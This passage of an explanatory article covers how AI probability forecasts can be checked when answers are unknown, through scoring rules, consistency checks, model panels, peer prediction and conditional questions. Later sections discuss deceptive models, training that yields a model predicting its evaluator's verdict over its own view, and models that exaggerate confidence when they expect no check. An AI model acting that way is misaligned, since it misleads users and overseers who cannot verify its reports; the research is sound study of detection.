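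The fall in accuracy is consistent with the theorem that a suitable correction always improves the Brier score, because accuracy can fall while the Brier score improves. Suppose the model gives a true claim a probability of 0.6 in one wording and 0.3 in another, and the correction changes both to 0.45. The average Brier score improves from 0.325 to 0.3025, but the model now puts the claim on the wrong side of 50% both times instead of once.

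Another idea, which Dragonevskiy has not yet tested, is to let a model quote one price at which it would buy a contract and a higher price at which it would sell. It could then quote 0.1 and 0.9 when it has no basis for an estimate, and 0.5 for both when a coin is known to be fair. With a single price, it would have to quote 0.5 in both cases, and training could not distinguish a real lack of information from the vagueness that the penalty encourages. The model might quote wide gaps between the prices for everything, so training would also have to reward narrow gaps on questions with known answers.

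## Using bets when the answer cannot be checked

Brier scores, betting profits and most training rewards depend on a known outcome, but people often want a probability because they have no way to find out the answer. In those cases, researchers check a model's answers against one another, test it on similar questions that do have answers, or compare it with other models. These checks catch errors, but a model can pass them and still be wrong on the questions that nobody can check.

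### Why the answer is missing

Some forecasts can't be checked until after people have to act on them. A town planning a sea wall needs to know now how much the ice sheets will raise the sea by 2100, but nobody can check that forecast until then.

Other questions are never answered. If a judge keeps a suspect in jail, nobody finds out whether he would have committed a crime on bail. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) point out in *Scalable Delphi* that many risk estimates have a similar problem. Suppose a model estimates that a certain kind of attacker has a 20% chance of breaking into a hospital's network. One failed attack would be consistent with that estimate, but also with an estimate of 2% or 60%.

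Some questions have a correct answer that the person asking can't check. A chess engine may rate a position as lost for reasons no grandmaster can follow, and most patients can't tell whether a model has read their scan correctly.

Acting on a forecast can also make it impossible to check. If a model gives a dam a 40% chance of failing within ten years and the owner repairs it, nobody will learn whether it would have failed without the repair.

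### A bet that nobody can settle

A contract that pays 1 if an event happens is worthless if nobody will ever pay out, however probable the event is, so its price doesn't show how likely traders think the event is. Scoring rules fail for the same reason, because they use the outcome to penalize misreporting. If the outcome is never known, a model loses nothing by stating 90% when its actual estimate is 50%.

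A long delay also weakens a bet. At 3% interest, a contract guaranteed to pay 1 in 2100 is worth about 0.11 today. A buyer can correct for this by comparing the bet's price with the price of a guaranteed payment on the same date, but a model trained in 2026 can't learn from a reward that arrives in 2100.

One remedy is to appoint somebody to decide who won. The bet is then about the verdict. Suppose a reviewer accepts true claims with probability *a* and false ones with probability *b*. A model that believes a claim with probability *p* gets the best expected Brier score by reporting

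*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*).

If the reviewer accepts 95% of true claims and 30% of false ones, a model that gives a claim a 20% chance of being true should report 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.43. The scoring rule is still proper, but it rewards an honest forecast of whether the reviewer will accept the claim, not of whether the claim is true.

### Looking for contradictions

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed a way to find errors without knowing the correct answers. The researcher picks questions whose true answers must obey some rule, and looks for replies that break it. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives a lower number, at least one of the two estimates is wrong, though the test can't show which.

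One test of this approach used Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board can't change who is winning. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Across 200,000 such positions, its rating shifted by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. Even a player who could never beat Leela can see that some of those ratings are wrong. Letting the engine search eight times as many moves reduced the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

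The language models of the time did much worse on forecasting questions. The table shows how often they broke a rule badly, by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Different wordings get the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
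| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together, its failures on the first rule fell to 2.9%, but its failures to answer reworded questions consistently rose to 17.3%.

The method also works on decisions that have no agreed right answer. GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and then judged versions of the same suspects with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases it refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record.

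A model that contradicts itself must have made an error, but a consistent model may still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a perfectly coherent forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. More coherent models tend to be more accurate, but researchers learned this from questions with known outcomes, and it may not hold for questions whose answers can't be checked.

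### A good record on similar questions

Organisations often use the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, to estimate risks they cannot observe. Experts give estimates and reasons independently, read an anonymous summary of everyone's views, and then revise their answers. A study usually takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz replace the experts with a language model that plays five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. They also use a model as the mediator.

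To check the estimates, the researchers tested the specialists on similar questions with known answers. They used three cybersecurity benchmarks, which are sets of hacking tasks with published success rates for various AI agents. They hid one agent's rate and asked the specialists to estimate it from the others. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean of the other rates. The two models' calibration errors were only 1.6 to 4.1 points.

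The calibration errors understate how far off single estimates are, because overestimates and underestimates in the same band cancel out. On one benchmark, GPT-5.1 had a calibration error of 1.6 points, but its estimates missed the true rate by 5.7 points on average. The specialists also gave a plausible range with each estimate, which contained the true value only 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

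A model's good record on questions that can be checked carries over to questions that can't only if both require the same knowledge and skill. In the benchmark test, the model could compare the hidden agent with a list of similar agents. No such list exists for estimating the chance that a criminal group with AI help will succeed. Even within the test, the largest calibration gap on one benchmark occurred when the hidden agent had beaten every agent on the list.

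The questions that people can check must also be at least as hard as the ones they can't. This is doubtful, because subjects with quick, clear answers usually have better data. Calibration can fail to carry over even between ordinary subjects. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a Llama model whose calibration did not carry over from trivia to everyday situations.

Lorenz and Fritz regard good calibration on similar questions as necessary but not sufficient for trust, and they also compare the model with human experts. When asked how likely someone was to develop working malware with AI help, GPT-5.1 gave estimates within 5.0 points of one human panel's on average. But two human panels differed by 16.6 points, so closely matching one of them is weak evidence.

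Both models' median estimates of the ice sheets' contribution to sea level in 2050 under strong warming were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' median of 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. A good record on hacking benchmarks is no reason to prefer one of these figures over another.

### When models agree

The five specialists in Scalable Delphi are less independent than they appear. In an exercise on ransomware, estimates from different specialists played by the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, and by only 0.5 after the specialists read the summary. When different models played the same specialist, the estimates differed by 4.8 points before the summary and 4.4 after. A panel of several models therefore provides more variety, but agreement among the models is good evidence only if they make different mistakes.

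Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their mistakes are uncorrelated, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, this rises to 8.8%. A user who treats their agreement as two independent opinions therefore gives it too much weight.

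Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open models on claims with known answers. Even after they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. Pairing models from different families helped little. When they read the verdicts from the models' internal numbers, mixed pairs were less correlated than same-family pairs (0.26 versus 0.36), but both models still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method of reading the numbers, mixed pairs did slightly worse.

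Contradictions can expose some shared mistakes. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, we can tell without an answer key that both have made an error. But if both accept only that 61 is larger, their answers look the same as correct agreement. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to pick out shared mistakes. It ranked a shared mistake above a correct agreement 82% of the time on familiar kinds of claims, but only about 65% of the time on unfamiliar ones. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

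Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the mistakes of more accurate models are more alike. In one extreme case, models from Google and Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified pupils' difficulties in maths lessons. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with human experts.

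### Rewarding models for predicting one another

Peer prediction turns agreement into a kind of bet that needs no outcome. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. One model answers a question, and a separate model, called the expert, predicts what another model answered. The first model's score is

ln P(other answer, given this answer) − ln P(other answer).

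If the expert gives the other model's answer a probability of 0.5 before reading the first model's answer and 0.8 after, the first model scores ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If the probability falls to 0.2 instead, it scores −0.92. The expert earns a logarithmic score for its predictions, so it does best by reporting the probabilities it actually assigns.

The idea is that honest, informative answers all reflect the same world and so help to predict one another. If all the models start from the same probabilities for what everyone will answer, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. No model can expect to do better in any other equilibrium. Real models don't share all their starting assumptions, but Qiu, Carroll and Allen prove that the result holds approximately for large and varied groups.

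Peer prediction can expose a deceptive model much more capable than the expert. When language models acted as ordinary judges, they did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu, Carroll and Allen also used it to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. The model recovered most of its lost truthfulness, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters.

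Peer prediction can't detect a mistake that all the models share. Suppose yes and no are equally common, and each model's answer matches some common influence 90% of the time. Two answers then agree 82% of the time, and the average score is 0.82 × ln(0.82/0.5) + 0.18 × ln(0.18/0.5) = 0.22. The score is the same whether the influence is the truth or a myth that every model learned from the same websites. The theorem shows that models do well by answering honestly, which helps against lying but not against honest errors. It doesn't rule out every coordinated lie either, because every score would stay the same if all the models swapped yes and no and the experts knew it.

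### Questions about "what if"

The best AI systems now roughly match top human forecasters, but almost entirely on questions about what will happen. Decisions often depend on conditional questions, such as how likely a recession is if the opposition wins the next election. A bet on a recession can cover this case if both sides get their money back when the opposition loses. Its fair price is then the probability of a recession given an opposition win.

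Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand conditional questions. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems were still behind superforecasters on these questions and expected gradual improvement. A more precise measurement was then a few months away.

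Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show what a decision would cause. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election. The opposition wins 80% of the time if the economy is weak and 40% if it is strong. Whoever wins, a weak economy stays weak 70% of the time and a strong one turns weak 20% of the time. The chance of a weak economy after the election is then 53% if the opposition wins and 33% if it loses, although the result has no effect on the economy. A voter who read these forecasts as cause and effect would wrongly conclude that electing the opposition makes a weak economy more likely.

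The misleading gap disappears if the forecaster considers weak and strong economies separately. Alexander suggests having an AI do this for many background conditions at once. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI. The result is still wrong if the list of conditions leaves out something important, and he found no studies of how well the approach works.

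Nobody can rerun a real election, so the institute is turning to *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can replay a saved game many times with one decision changed, then compare the true effect of that decision with a model's forecast. This should show whether a model can tell a conditional question from a causal one. Researchers will find it harder to infer how large its errors would be in a real economy, because a game has fixed rules and far fewer hidden causes.

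### Forecasts of AI progress

Good general forecasters have done badly at predicting AI. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year at 5%. There are seven of these famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Alexander had listed the forecast as a failure the day before, probably because OpenAI had released a solution to another, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September.

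A forecast of 5% has a Brier score of 0.90 when the event happens, close to the worst possible score of 1. But events given 5% should happen one time in 20, so a single surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting. It is more worrying when several groups err in the same direction. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares various groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

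These misses are not independent, because many of the questions depend on the overall speed of AI development. The superforecasters in Todd's comparison had earned their reputation on geopolitics, and they did not forecast AI as well, though some experts doubt that there is anything unusual to explain. Human and AI forecasters also erred in the same direction, so anyone reassured by their agreement was misled.

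The Riemann proof also shows how computers can verify an answer that people can't check themselves. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. No one could read that much, but by the next day independent mathematicians had confirmed the proof with several checking programs, so nobody has to rely on Claude's confidence in it. Few questions outside mathematics and software can be checked this way.

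### An honest answer or an approved one

When users can't check a claim, they depend on the model to report what it believes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues argue in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that rewarding a model's answers can't guarantee that it will do so.

Suppose developers train a model to judge whether code is correct, and reward it for matching an engineer's verdicts. The model might learn to report its own view of the code, or it might learn to predict what the engineer will say, which Friedl and colleagues call simulating the evaluation. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, both strategies give the same answers and earn the same reward. But if later code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, a model that learned to report its own view will report the bug, while one that learned to predict the engineer will call the code correct.

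Their main theorem generalises this example. If the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong somewhere else, a training method that does not distinguish between equally successful models may produce the one that simulates the evaluation. A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every model that earns the highest reward must be dishonest, because it has to repeat those mistakes.

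Both results concern idealised models that always choose the best-rewarded answer in training. They also assume that the model and its developers divide the world up in the same way, so that a question means the same thing to both. The main theorem shows that training may produce the dishonest model, but not how likely that is. Real training methods rarely favour all strategies equally, and they may favour whichever is simpler to learn, which could be honesty. The theorem also covers only methods that judge a model by its behaviour, so it does not rule out rewarding honesty by inspecting a model's internal numbers.

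Friedl and colleagues discuss plain assertions, such as "the sun is shining", and set probabilities aside, but their reasoning extends to probabilities too. Suppose the developers calculate Brier scores from the engineer's verdicts. One model states the probability that the code is correct, and another states the probability that the engineer will approve it. These probabilities are identical while the engineer is always right, but with a reviewer who accepts 30% of false claims, they can be as far apart as the 0.20 and 0.43 in the earlier example. The paper also has a more general result about any two goals that training can't distinguish, which applies here if the goals differ enough outside training.

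A proper scoring rule doesn't solve this, because it works only if the judge wants a high score and will actually be scored. A bettor who wants money has a reason to be honest in every bet that will be settled. A model in everyday use usually gets no score, so its honesty depends on what it learned to aim for in training.

### Knowing which answers count

A model may also be able to tell which of its answers someone will score. A question with a closing date and a named data source looks like part of a forecasting tournament, while a question about how a war would have gone with different generals does not. If a model were careful only with the first kind, its record would still look excellent, because nobody can score the second kind.

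This needn't involve any plan to deceive. Suppose a model gains a little from sounding confident, perhaps because users rate such answers higher. Let the gain be *b* times the stated probability *q*, and let *c* be the chance that someone later checks the answer and applies a Brier penalty. If the model believes *p*, the best report is

*q* = *p* + *b*/(2*c*),

up to a maximum of 1. With *b* = 0.01 and a check on every answer, the model exaggerates by half a percentage point. If only one answer in 20 gets a check, it exaggerates by 10 points. If it knows that nobody will ever check, it states 100%.

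Random checks therefore work only if they are frequent enough and the model can't predict them. Peer prediction similarly hides from a model whether its answer will be scored or used as the answer to predict. If questions are expensive to check, a company can have experts verify a random sample. That isn't possible for questions nobody can ever settle, but researchers can mix in questions that look impossible to settle but have answers the researchers know, such as the results of replayed games. A model that is well calibrated on those is more likely to be well calibrated on the rest, provided it can't recognise which questions have known answers.

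### Using a probability without an answer

If the answer will come too late, the user can ask the model for forecasts on the same subject that resolve within months, and check how accurate they are. Good results are some evidence that its forecasts for next year are reliable, but much weaker evidence about its forecasts for 2100. She can also ask several different models and compare their answers with the probability at which her decision would change. Suppose a sea wall is worth building if the chance of a serious flood is above 10%. If the estimates range from 20 to 50%, they all support building it. If they range from 3 to 30%, they don't settle the decision, and she might prefer a low wall that the town can raise later. Recent forecasts of AI progress have tended to be too slow, which is a reason to prepare for faster change than current forecasts suggest.

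If nobody will ever observe the answer, the reasons behind a number are more useful than the number. Lorenz and Fritz asked how much victims pay when they pay a ransom. According to the briefing, 30% of victims paid, and those who did paid $550,000 on average, but four of the five specialists in each panel started from $165,000, the average over all victims. The researchers found the misunderstanding by reading the reasoning and fixed it by asking a clearer question. For a "what if" question, the user can ask for the probability under each option with the background conditions spelled out, then change one assumption at a time. A user who will face the same choice many times can sometimes choose at random in a few cases and measure the average effect directly.

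Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, adds that working through possible futures helps decision-makers, who miss this benefit if they only read a number.

If the answer exists but the user can't verify it, she can ask for something that she or a computer can check, such as a proof, a program that runs or an exact quotation from a source. Otherwise she can pay an expert to check a random sample of the model's answers. If the expert checks 100 answers to which the model assigned a 90% probability and finds 70 of them right, she can treat "90%" as about 70% on questions of that kind. With only 100 answers, the true figure could easily be 9 points higher or lower.
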